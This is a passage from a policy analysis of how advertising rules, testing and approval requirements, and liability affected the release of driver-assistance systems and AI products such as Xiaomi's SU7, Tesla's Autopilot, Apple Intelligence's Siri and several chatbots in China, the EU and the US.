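Two products arrived late that spring, but the advertising rule probably delayed neither. Tesla had planned a limited trial of its driving software in China from March 17 to April 16. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) reports that Tesla put the trial on hold several days before the crash, so neither the crash nor the meeting can have caused the delay. Xiaomi pushed back the debut of its first sport utility vehicle, the YU7, according to Fortune. The crash is a more likely reason than the rule, because a company can rewrite an advertisement quickly and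 gains little by delaying a car to do so. Xiaomi launched the YU7 in late June, with lidar in every version, and announced 289,000 orders in the first hour.

Level 2 installation also kept rising. The ministry's figures imply a penetration rate of about 67% in the last five months of 2025, up from 62.6% in the first seven, assuming slightly less than half of the year's sales came in those last five months.

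These figures rule out a long delay across the industry, but not a short one. Level 2 spread by about eight percentage points in the year to July 2026, or two-thirds of a point a month, so the annual figures would barely show it if every carmaker had postponed its new systems by a month. A proper test would compare when each carmaker promised a feature with when drivers received it, and would separate delays caused by the wording rule from those caused by the new approval of updates.

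### Was it the crash or the rule that hurt sales?

Orders for the Xiaomi SU7 fell 55% in April 2025, according to a Deutsche Bank note cited by Fortune. The crash is a much better explanation for the drop than the advertising rule, which arrived in the same month.

The crash became national news at the start of April, and about half of the month's orders came before the ministry's meeting. The crash involved only one carmaker, while the rule applied to all of them. If buyers had lost interest because carmakers could no longer advertise "smart driving", sales should have weakened across the industry. But retail car sales were about 14% higher than a year earlier in April and 13% higher in May, according to the China Passenger Car Association. Government subsidies for trading in old cars helped, and could have hidden a small effect of the rule. Buyers switching from Xiaomi to competitors could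 not have hidden such an effect, because Xiaomi sold only about 1.5% of the cars in China in April.

Deliveries reacted more slowly than orders. According to Citi's figures in Fortune, retail sales of the SU7 fell only from 29,200 in March to 27,200 in April, presumably because Xiaomi was still delivering cars ordered before the crash. By Deutsche Bank's count, weekly deliveries then fell from 7,200 in the third week of April to 5,200 in the second week of May. The bank also blamed the dispute over the carbon-fibre bonnet, but reports that more than 300 buyers wanted to cancel appeared only in May, so the dispute explains the continuing weakness that month better than the sudden fall in April.

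The crash may have reduced the gain from releasing driver assistance more than the rule did, at least for a while. Three deaths give buyers a reason to doubt advertising claims, whereas banning two terms makes those claims less impressive.

### Apple's "Available Now"

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, was the first body in the United States to rule on Apple's advertising. Companies follow its decisions voluntarily, so it could not compel Apple to do anything. *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (BBB National Programs, April 22, 2025) concerned the words "Available Now" at the top of Apple's page about Apple Intelligence.

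The heading appeared above descriptions of features that Apple had not yet released when the iPhone 16 went on sale. Apple delivered several of them in updates between October 2024 and March 2025, but not the new Siri, which also appeared under the heading. Apple had explained the schedule in footnotes and small print, but NAD found that these were not clear enough or close enough to the claim. It recommended that Apple stop suggesting that features were available when they were not. Apple disagreed with the findings about the features it had since released, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

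The decision came seven months after the iPhone 16 went on sale. By then Apple had released the other features, postponed Siri and withdrawn the Siri advertisements, so NAD was too late to delay any release. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, credits NAD's recommendations with the removal of a video demonstrating Siri. But BBB National Programs reports that Apple permanently discontinued the video during the inquiry and that NAD therefore did not review it. The inquiry may have led Apple to remove the video sooner, but Apple could already no longer justify showing it because Siri was delayed.

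NAD's findings had more influence in court. Buyers had sued Apple in March 2025, and their lawyers quoted the findings in an amended complaint. A nonbinding decision can therefore increase what a company expects to pay in a lawsuit, even if the company ignores the decision.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, often uses its legal powers against advertising claims instead of the products themselves. Loeb & Loeb describe its case against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as over 98% accurate when tests found it was 53% accurate. The proposed order would bar Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. In a case about a weapons scanner from Evolv Technologies, the FTC required the company to let customers cancel their contracts. This is a stronger remedy because the company can lose sales it made by exaggerating.

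### What $250 million comes to

Apple agreed to settle the buyers' case for $250 million, which would be one of its largest settlements if a judge approves it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment*. The settlement covers phones bought in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. The buyers' lawyers count 37,078,131 of them (Clarkson, Cotchett, King and colleagues, *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement therefore comes to $6.74 per phone before costs.

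The lawyers planned to ask for up to $70 million in fees. Expenses, administration and awards to the named plaintiffs would take about $6 million more, leaving just under $174 million, or $4.69 per phone. But only owners who file a claim are paid, so the size of each payment depends on how many file.

| Phones claimed | Share of all phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1 million | 100% | $4.69 |
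| 7.0 million | 19% | $25 (the standard payment) |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 (the lawyers' estimate of the overpayment) |
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 (the maximum) |

In November 2026 the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably get at least $61.06 per phone, according to Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*. Payments can be that high only if owners claim for fewer than 8% of the phones, which would leave most buyers with nothing. Such a low claim rate would be normal for this kind of case. TidBITS's *Apple Settles More Personalized Siri Delay Lawsuit for $250 Million* (2026) cites an FTC study that found a median claim rate of 3% when people receive notice by email.

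Most buyers still had a working phone, so it is fairer to compare the $25 settlement payment with the amount they overpaid than with the full price of the phone. The lawyers' experts estimated the overpayment with a survey in which people chose between phones with different features and prices. They found that the promise of the new Siri added 5.5% to what buyers would pay, which is $61.06 at the average price of about $1,110 and $2.26 billion for all the phones. The settlement is 11% of that total. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, instead compares the $25 with the price of an $800 iPhone, which is below the average, and calls it little consolation to someone who bought the phone for features that never arrived.

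The plaintiffs' experts estimated the 5.5%, which measures the value of a feature that never arrives. Apple delivered the new Siri in September 2026, so buyers lost less than that, but the two-year delay still reduced the feature's value because people keep a phone for about four years. Apple argued that it owed nothing once it had delivered the features, that it had told buyers from the start that features would arrive over time, and that people buy iPhones for many other reasons. No court ruled on any of these arguments.

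The total settlement matters more for deterrence than the size of each payment, because Apple gets no money back if few people claim. If Apple earned $400 on each phone, for example, $250 million would be the profit on 625,000 phones, or 1.7% of those covered. If the Siri advertisements added more sales than that, Apple profited from them even after paying the settlement. Apple presumably also spent money on its defence, and the settlement does not cover the separate cases that shareholders have brought over the delay.

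The settlement is not yet final. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated July 17, does not decide whether Apple broke the law. It scheduled the final hearing for September 2027, but the judge later moved it to February 24, 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). Owners have until December 21, 2026, to file claims, and Lake notes that an appeal would further delay payments.

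### California's case against Tesla

California could put more pressure on Tesla, because the company needs licences from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to make and sell cars there. In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both systems were Level 2. The DMV also objected to Tesla's claim that the system could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat.

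The case took three and a half years. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold and said it would suspend sales if Tesla did not address the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla also sued to overturn the finding.

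In November 2022, four months after the accusation, Tesla opened its Full Self-Driving beta to everyone in North America who had paid for it. The unresolved accusation evidently did not make Tesla more cautious, though a quick ruling might have.

Tesla eventually changed the product, but not in a way that made the software more reliable. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. Cruise control remained standard, but drivers who also wanted the car to steer had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for $99 a month. The DMV had objected to the name, so Tesla could have kept the free steering function and renamed it. Dropping it solved the legal problem and gave drivers a reason to subscribe. The ruling may have influenced the timing, but the subscription income would have been reason enough for the change.

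### Do names change what drivers believe?

The case for regulating names depends on whether a name changes what drivers think a car can do. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, reports a survey of about 2,000 drivers. Teoh gave them the names of five Level 2 systems, without the carmakers' names, and asked what would be safe to do while using each one. Nearly half (48%) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", while 33% or fewer thought so for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

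Many of these drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect the system's reputation as well as its name. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem by inventing names. Its researchers introduced 90 people to the same driver-assistance system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for the rest. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% overestimated what the system could do, compared with 11% in the other group. But the AutonoDrive group's briefing stressed the system's abilities, while the DriveAssist group's stressed its limits, so the study measured the combined effect of the name and the briefing. Regulators may find that more useful than the effect of the name alone, since buyers usually hear a product's name as part of a sales pitch.

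Hours in a car that steers itself seem to influence drivers' beliefs at least as much as the system's name does. A survey IIHS published in 2022 found that 53% of regular Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of regular Autopilot users and 12% of regular ProPILOT Assist users. The name "Super Cruise" suggests cruise control, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways.

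Renaming the system should therefore help most in the showroom and during the first weeks of ownership. Someone who has driven with the system for a year without an incident already has an opinion of it, and seeing "assisted driving" on a website will do little to change that. These studies support the claim that exaggerated names mislead people, but none of them measured crashes, so they can't show how many injuries a better name would prevent.

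### When the rule arrives too late, or has the opposite effect

Slow enforcement weakens these rules because the advantage of being first is often short. Suppose an exaggerated claim earns a firm 5 a month for a year, 60 in total, before competitors catch up. If a regulator stops the claim after seven months, as long as NAD took with Apple, the firm has already earned 35. That is more than the 20 it pays for the harm, so it still gains by releasing early. The regulator would have to act within four months to make the firm wait. The Tesla case took more than three years, which would have been far too late to affect the decision.

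A penalty that takes back past gains doesn't have to come so quickly. A fine of 20 on top of the lost sales would leave the firm with 15 after seven months, less than the 20 from waiting. A firm that expected the fine would therefore do better to wait.

A ban on advertising unfinished features could also lead firms to release them sooner. A firm that can win buyers with a promise, as Apple may have done with Siri, has less reason to release an unfinished feature. If a rule forbids the promise, the firm in the worked example earns nothing extra by waiting and 40 by releasing the unfinished version, so it will release. Users will then face faults that would otherwise not have reached them.

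Apple's argument that delivery cancels the damages would create similar pressure if courts accepted it, because a company being sued could reduce the damages it owed by releasing the feature quickly, whatever its condition. Apple does not seem to have done this. It reached a settlement in principle in December 2025, nine months before the new Siri came out, so it had no legal reason to hurry after that.

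NAD's approach reduces this danger because companies can still announce future features. Apple could have advertised the new Siri if it had stated just as prominently, next to the claim, that the feature was not yet available. Some people would have bought the phone anyway and others would have waited, but Apple would have had less reason to release the unfinished version.

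## Do testing and approval requirements slow deployment?

Testing and approval requirements can determine when a product is released, because a company may not sell it until it meets them. China took about two years to permit its first Level 3 cars, and chatbots and phone features have reached some countries several months late. Level 2 driver assistance has not been clearly delayed so far, but its compulsory tests do not start until January 1, 2027. Several of the delays came from privacy or competition law and did little to make the products more reliable.

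### Permission to update a car

In February 2025, two Chinese agencies issued a notice under which a carmaker's obligations before an over-the-air update depend on what the update changes. The law firm CMS distinguishes four cases.

| The update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model's registered specifications unchanged | File the update with the authorities |
| Changes those specifications | Get a permit for the changed product, then file |
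| Involves automated driving | Get a permit under the rules for admitting new vehicles |
| Removes a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

The agencies also expanded the registered specifications to include sensors, driver-assistance and parking functions, and how the car communicates with its driver. An update that lets a car change lanes by itself will therefore probably need a permit, while a small correction to existing software will not.

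Carmakers used to invite thousands of owners to try unfinished driver assistance on public roads. At the April 2025 meeting, officials told them to stop these trials unless they had approval, and to send out fewer updates. Nobody seems to have published a count of updates before and after, so the effect on how often carmakers send them is unknown. The most likely case of a delay is the trial that Tesla paused a month after the notice. Tesla told customers it was still completing the necessary process.

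The strict rule on defects gives carmakers a reason not to admit to them. A company that calls its correction an improvement can keep its factory running. The market regulator inspects updates to catch this, but the notice sets no penalties of its own. Under the older recall rules, a company that fails to file information and ignores an order to do so faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. At a profit of 3,000 yuan per car, it could earn back the maximum fine by selling 67 cars. The ministry's power to decide which models go on sale gives companies a much stronger reason to obey.

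Carmakers must also report any driver-assistance crash within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt. Every quarter they report how far their cars have driven with the system on and how often it switched itself off. The authorities therefore get the figures needed to calculate crash rates, but buyers still don't.

### What the Level 2 standard requires

The compulsory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, covers three classes of system. Basic single-lane and multi-lane systems are allowed only on highways and urban expressways, and the multi-lane systems change lanes only when the driver starts the manoeuvre. The third class, navigation-assisted driving, has to meet the most requirements. The details below come mainly from the drafting committee's explanation of the September 2025 draft, and the numbers may have changed since.

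Every navigation-assisted system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the deadline for each step when the driver keeps ignoring the warnings.

| | First warning | Stronger warning | Order to take control | Car begins to bring itself to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 23 s |
| Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | 10 s | 20 s | – | 30 s |

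A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 767 metres in 23 seconds and 167 metres in the five seconds before the first warning, far more than the 64 metres the students near Tongling may have had. Monitoring can stop a driver from sleeping or watching a film, but the car still has to handle whatever appears while the driver briefly looks away.

A driver who keeps ignoring the system is locked out of it for at least 30 minutes. The lockout follows one automatic stop, two orders to take control after the driver has looked away, or three stronger warnings within half an hour. Cars must also record data that investigators can use after a crash. In the Tongling crash, the main public evidence was Xiaomi's own log.

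European countries approve similar systems under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The Chinese draft was stricter in several ways:

- Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, whereas the UN rule lets some systems drop this requirement on highways at up to 130 km/h.
- The car must check at every start, by biometrics or a login, that the driver has completed training, and drivers must confirm at least every 30 days that they understand the instructions.
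- Most track tests take place at the highest speed that the driver can set.
- The UN rule does not require the car to record data about the system.

The committee took the lockout from the revised UN rule, so the two standards do not differ on that point. Gasgoo calls the Chinese standard stricter overall, while the ministry, as reported in 经济参考报's *组合驾驶辅助系统安全强制国标发布* (2026), calls it "more detailed". The software-safety firm Validas says China makes formal functional-safety and cybersecurity processes compulsory for Level 2. Validas sells help with such processes, so it has a reason to stress how much work they involve.

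### What the tests can reveal

The draft had 46 track tests, plus 16 night tests for systems that work in the dark. The test scenarios include roadworks, an overturned vehicle, a child crossing and a scooter cutting in. In the roadworks test, the car must avoid every barrier and vehicle, but it may use emergency braking to do so.

A system that relied on the SU7's reported warning distance would struggle with this test. A car needs about 69 metres to brake from 120 km/h, so one that detects a barrier at 64 metres cannot stop in time. From 100 km/h, a system that reacts in half a second can stop in 62 metres. A carmaker whose system fails could fit better sensors, program the car to change lanes earlier, or lower the system's top speed. All three would make the car safer, and lowering the speed requires no new hardware.

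Each test takes place only once, so luck affects the result. A system that handles every scene 99 times out of 100 has only a 54% chance of passing all 62 tests, while one that hits the barrier in three attempts out of ten has a 70% chance of passing the roadworks test. Repeating the most dangerous scenes ten times would distinguish good systems from bad ones much better, but it would cost more.

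The cars must also complete 72 hours of driving on each type of road where the system works. At an average of 100 km/h on highways, that is 7,200 km. Testers would almost certainly notice a fault that occurs once every 1,000 km on average, but they would have only a 7% chance of encountering one that occurs once every 100,000 km. If a million owners each drove 1,000 km a year with the system on, they would encounter the rarer fault about 10,000 times a year.

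Laboratories can find some rare faults in other ways. They review the maker's safety analysis, and they simulate failed cameras and interrupted signals to see whether the car stays under control. Reviewing the analysis may matter more than the track tests, because it can show what the maker's engineers already knew. But it relies on the maker to document the product honestly and to vouch that the documents match it.

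### Extra time for models already on sale

The September 2025 draft gave existing models a year longer than new ones.

| | Everything except data recording | Data recording as well |
|---|---|---|
| Models seeking approval | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Models already approved | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The committee estimated that software changes take three months to a year and new hardware, such as a data recorder, about two years. In its account of the final standard, the ministry confirms the start date of January 1, 2027, but gives no separate date for existing models.

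The main features survived from draft to final text. A version published in April 2026 still had the three classes and graded warnings, and Gasgoo describes the 30-minute lockout as part of the final standard. Gasgoo's November article is probably wrong, however, that navigation-assisted systems must now switch off before junctions. That would be a drastic change from the 2025 draft, which required any system that works in cities to be able to drive straight across a junction. According to an earlier Gasgoo report, the April version still set requirements for junctions and roundabouts.

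If the final standard keeps the draft's dates, a carmaker has a good reason to get a new model approved in December 2026 instead of January 2027, since it gains a year before the tests apply. The many cheap cars with lidar at the Guangzhou show in November are only weak evidence of such a rush, because carmakers launch cars at that show every year and falling lidar prices explain these models just as well. Comparing monthly approvals with those of earlier years would provide better evidence.

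There is also little sign that carmakers delayed models to redesign them. They had more than 15 months between the standard's first draft and its start date, longer than the committee thought most software changes would take. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, advised foreign firms to start adapting before the text was final. The standard may therefore have already changed some products without delaying them, and launch dates would not show those changes.

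### Level 3 on a few roads

China has been much more cautious about Level 3. The industry ministry opened a pilot scheme in November 2023, chose nine groups of companies in June 2024 and issued the first two permits on December 15, 2025. One went to Changan for a version of its Deepal SL03 that can drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing. The other went to the state-owned carmaker BAIC for an Arcfox Alpha S that can do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Both must stay in one lane. Companies linked to the carmakers operated the cars, and the public could not buy them. Beijing issued number plates for its first three Level 3 cars on December 23.

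At these speeds a car can stop well within its sensors' range. It needs about 31 metres to brake from 80 km/h and 12 metres from 50. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) reports that the draft Level 3 standard made this a general rule by tying a car's speed to how far its sensors reach and how hard it can brake. The SU7 had no such limit when it approached the barrier near Tongling, because at Level 2 the law relied on the driver.

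The permit requirement delayed automated driving, but carmakers could still sell cars that steer themselves. NOA was legal at highway speed across the country as long as the driver supervised, and carmakers advertised the best of these systems as "L2.9". They could sell almost everything a buyer would notice about Level 3 without a permit, while leaving the driver responsible.

Germany's regulator was faster than China's, approving Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system in December 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. Customers could buy it the following May. According to press reports in early 2026, Mercedes left the system out of its revised S-Class because the system was expensive and few people wanted it. Faster approval in China might therefore not have put many Level 3 cars on the road.

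China's case-by-case permits should matter less once a common standard is in place. The ministry issued one for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that makers must carry out simulations, track tests and road tests, and that Level 3 cars must check whether the driver is ready to take over. The previous version was voluntary, as Xiao and Ge (2026) note in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. A binding standard could speed up deployment because all carmakers would know what they have to prove. But the draft was much less detailed for Level 4, where no human is there to help, so officials may still have to judge those cars one by one.

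### Chatbots: registration and privacy

Delays are easier to measure for chatbots, because the same product often has a public launch date in several countries. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and gave access to a limited group of users. It opened the chatbot to everyone 168 days later, on August 31. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

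Google's Bard, which needed no approval, went from its first outside testers to the public in 43 days. If Baidu would otherwise have moved as fast, China's rules delayed Ernie Bot by about four months. The delay due to the rules was probably shorter, because Baidu had its own reasons to wait. Its chief executive admitted at the presentation that Ernie Bot was not perfect, and in June the company replaced the underlying model with a better one.

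Registration did not keep the market small, as 302 generative AI services had registered with the national regulator by the end of 2024. Guidance from that year asks companies to test a chatbot with at least 2,000 questions. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Most of the listed risks concern forbidden or discriminatory content, so a chatbot could do well on this test and still give bad advice on a subject such as scuba diving.

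Italy suspended ChatGPT on different legal grounds. On March 31, 2023, the country's privacy regulator announced that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, had not informed people properly and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on April 28 after adding clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and a question about age. The regulator had also complained that ChatGPT made false statements about people, but ChatGPT still made things up as often as before.

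Privacy law also delayed Bard in the European Union. Google had planned to launch there in June 2023, but the Irish regulator said it had not received the required assessment of the risks to personal data. Bard launched there on July 13, with more information for users and more control over their data. This was 114 days after its launch in the United States and Britain.

Meta's assistant took longer to reach Europe. The company released Meta AI in more than a dozen countries in April 2024. In June, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts and said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being. In March 2025 it released a text-only version there, which it had not trained on European users' posts.

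### Apple's delays in the EU and China

In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold Apple Intelligence back from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their systems to competitors. iPhones in the US got the first features on October 28, 2024, and those in the EU got them on March 31, 2025.

The law seems to have been one cause of the delay. Its rules for Apple covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Macs in the EU got the features in October. Missing language support was another cause. Apple Intelligence did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish until the March update, so many Europeans would have had little use for it before then.

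The delay happened to protect European iPhone owners from the false news headlines. Apple switched off its news summaries in January, after American and British users had found the fault and two months before the features reached European owners.

In China, iPhones still lacked Apple Intelligence a year after its American launch. Apple needed an approved Chinese model and chose Alibaba as a partner, and press reports attributed the wait to slow approval during the trade dispute with the United States. Samsung avoided this delay by using Baidu's registered model in the Chinese version of its S24 phones, which came out in January 2024. Holt reports that the new Siri's status in the EU and China was also unsettled at first.

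The table lists the delays by legal ground. The one case without a legal ground is Google's AI Overviews, which reached the first EU countries ten months after the United States. Google does not seem to have named a law as the reason.

| Rule or ground | Product | Delay | What changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration of generative AI | Ernie Bot | 168 days from limited to public release | A better model; checks on content |
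| Privacy law, Italy | ChatGPT | 28 days offline | Privacy information, right to object, question about age |
| Privacy law, EU | Bard | 114 days after the US | More information and control for users |
| Privacy law, EU | Meta AI | 336 days after its wider launch | Text only; no training on Europeans' posts |
| Competition law, EU | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 154 days after the US | More languages; news summaries switched off |
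| None stated | AI Overviews in the EU | 316 days after the US | Fixes for joke pages and odd questions |
| China's Level 3 permits | Deepal SL03 and Arcfox Alpha S | 25 months from pilot scheme to permits | Limits on speed, lanes and roads |
| China's approval of updates | Level 2 driver assistance | Unknown | More testing before release, if carmakers comply |
| GB 47955-2026 | New Level 2 models | None yet; starts January 1, 2027 | Possibly changes made in advance |

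Each figure is the longest delay the rule could have caused, since companies also wait for translations, better models or a quieter month. The AI Overviews case shows that a company may hold a product back for most of a year even when no law clearly requires it.

Regulators demanded changes that matched the laws they were enforcing. Privacy regulators obtained privacy controls, but none required companies to prove that their chatbots' answers were correct. Where a late product was also more reliable, this was mostly because users elsewhere had already found the faults. A country can gain a lot by waiting, but this fails if every country waits, because somebody has to find the faults first.

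### When a delay costs more than it saves

Delay does harm if the product is useful. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents 50 deaths a year but has faults that cause 20, so it saves 30 lives overall. A six-month test would find faults responsible for 15 of those 20 deaths, and the corrected system would save 45 lives a year. Delaying release for the test would lead to 15 more deaths during those six months. If the maker would otherwise have corrected the same faults a year after release, testing first saves 22.5 lives in that year, compared with 30 for immediate release, so the delay does more harm than good. If the faults would have lasted three years, testing first saves 112.5 lives over that period, compared with 90. Both choices save the same number of lives if the faults would have lasted 18 months.

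The case for a compulsory test is strongest for faults that makers are slow to find or have little reason to fix. It is weak for a chatbot fault that thousands of users report on the first day, unless the fault does serious harm that day. Without published crash rates, nobody outside the carmakers can calculate how strong the case is for testing cars.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT provides a rare measurement of the effects of a delay. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the suspension, then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time. The suspension thus reduced output only briefly, and users could get around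 it fairly easily, which a carmaker's customers can't do when a car lacks approval.

### Who can afford the test

Testing, like development, costs small carmakers more per car. If testing and documents cost 20 million yuan per model, a carmaker that sells 200,000 of that model pays 100 yuan per car, and one that sells 10,000 pays 2,000. Suppliers such as Momenta can spread some of this cost by using the same safety analysis for many customers, but each model still needs its own approval. This would push small carmakers further towards buying systems instead of developing their own.

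Large companies also helped write the test. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Huawei's affiliate Yinwang, Xiaomi, BYD, Tesla, Xpeng, Volkswagen and Toyota among the drafters. Six companies supplied cars for trial runs in the summer of 2025, and the committee adjusted some test scenarios after seeing the results. In its explanation, the committee does not say whether the changes made the scenarios easier or harder. The public had one week to comment on the April 2026 version.

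That does not prove the drafters wrote the rules to benefit themselves. Regulators need engineers who know how these systems fail, and the committee had collected 1,764 comments from 64 organisations on an earlier text. A carmaker, like the firms in the worked example, could also sincerely want a hard test for everyone. Publishing the six trial cars' results, even without names, would show how hard the test is.

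### Competing on what the test leaves out

Once every car on sale has passed the test, Gasgoo expects carmakers to compete instead on comfort, smoothness, speed through traffic and promises to pay for accidents. Some of this competition could undo the test's safety gains. A system that leaves larger gaps between cars is safer but slower in traffic, and a buyer on a test drive will notice the slowness first. Buyers may also prefer a car that warns them less often, so many carmakers will probably issue each warning at the last moment the standard allows.

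Makers can also design for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and made them run more cleanly during it, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Even without such open cheating, engineers who know the 46 scenes can tune a driving system until it passes them, and learn little about how it handles a barrier at a different angle. Changing some scenes every year without notice would make this harder, as would checking cars bought from ordinary dealers.

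Chinese officials have started to look beyond the fixed tests. In August 2026 four agencies began a year of inspections that check, among other things, whether carmakers have tested driver assistance adequately, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models. In October officials proposed rules for testing during development. The Level 2 standard also leaves out assisted parking. The ministry published a separate draft covering assisted parking on October 20, 2026, and is taking comments until December 19.

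## Does making firms pay for harm slow deployment?

There is no clear case of a carmaker or chatbot company postponing a release for fear of having to pay for the harm. Lawsuits probably pushed chatbot companies to add safeguards, but only two or three years after their products came out. BYD offered to pay for accidents itself in order to get more people to use the feature. Liability can delay a release only if the firm expects to bear a large enough share of the harm (s in the worked example), and at Level 2 the driver bears most of the cost.

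### Why the driver pays at Level 2

In September 2025 a Chinese driver surnamed Wang left home drunk, switched on his car's driver assistance and went to sleep in the passenger seat. He had fitted an accessory that fools the driver-monitoring system. About 20 minutes later the car stopped in the road, and passers-by called the police. A court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

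In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case for other courts. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they turn on the system. The court reasoned that Level 2 technology can't drive safely on every road, so the person who turns it on is still the driver, even if they are sitting in the passenger seat.

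The same reasoning applies to minor offences. In 法治日报's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a discussion among lawyers, a former prosecutor says that if a Level 2 system runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and the penalty points, and current law has no way of passing them to the carmaker. After a crash, the police decide how much each road user was at fault. Compulsory insurance pays first, then commercial insurance, then the person responsible. The carmaker pays only if someone proves that the car was defective.

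A good argument for this arrangement is that the driver can see the road and press the brake, and might pay less attention if the carmaker covered every accident. But this assumes the driver has time to act, and near Tongling the driver had two to four seconds. A lawyer for the carmaker Geely said in the same discussion that an important cause of accidents is drivers treating driver assistance as a chauffeur. He is probably right, although carmakers' advertising encouraged that mistake.

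### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On September 7, 2026, the court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), an opinion of 24 articles on disputes involving AI. The court told judges how to apply existing law, above all the Civil Code, until the legislature passes special rules. It did not create a new kind of liability.

The most important rule for Level 2 covers crashes caused by both a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver, such as when a driver falls asleep and the system fails to sound the alarm. It is now clear that a victim can sue the driver and the carmaker or dealer together. *读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026) explains that each pays according to its responsibility, or equally if the court can't work out the shares. The court's own commentary stresses that this helps victims when the driver has no money and the insurance is too small.

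Suppose a crash causes 3 million yuan of damage, and a court holds the driver 60% responsible and the carmaker 40%. The driver has 1 million yuan of insurance and nothing else. A victim who sues only the driver recovers 1 million, while one who sues both also gets 1.2 million from the carmaker. The remaining 800,000 goes unpaid, because the carmaker doesn't have to cover the driver's share.

The carmaker bears 40% of the harm in that crash, but its release decision depends on the average over all crashes. If victims prove a defect in only one crash out of four, s is 0.1, well below the tipping point of 0.3 in the worked example. The effect of the opinion therefore depends largely on how often victims can prove a defect. They must show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though not that the carmaker was careless, and the proof is usually in the carmaker's data.

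Courts may now order carmakers to hand over true and complete records of what the system did, as far as the case requires. These records can show why the system switched off before a crash, but the victim still has to find an expert who can interpret them. 刘's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in concluding that carmakers can no longer escape blame by pointing out that the system switched itself off a second before impact. An academic quoted in the article wanted to put more of the burden of proof on whichever side has more information, but the court did not go that far for driver assistance.

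The opinion also covers misleading claims about how automated or capable a car is. Buyers can sue over them, and if the claim amounts to fraud, consumer law allows a refund plus three times the price. The total depends on whether the court uses the price of the whole car or only that of the driver-assistance option. A buyer would receive 800,000 yuan for a 200,000-yuan car, or 48,000 yuan for a 12,000-yuan option. If a thousand buyers won, the carmaker would owe 800 million yuan based on the car's price, or 48 million based on the option's. The larger sum might change how a carmaker advertises, though it could still release the same software under an honest description.

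The Civil Code also requires a carmaker that discovers a defect after the sale to promptly stop sales, warn owners or recall the cars, and to pay for any extra harm if it acts too slowly. This could matter to a company that keeps building cars with a known defect, as Xiaomi may have done in the five months after the Tongling crash. But the duty begins when the maker discovers the defect, which gives a careless company a reason not to look closely for defects.

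### The draft traffic law

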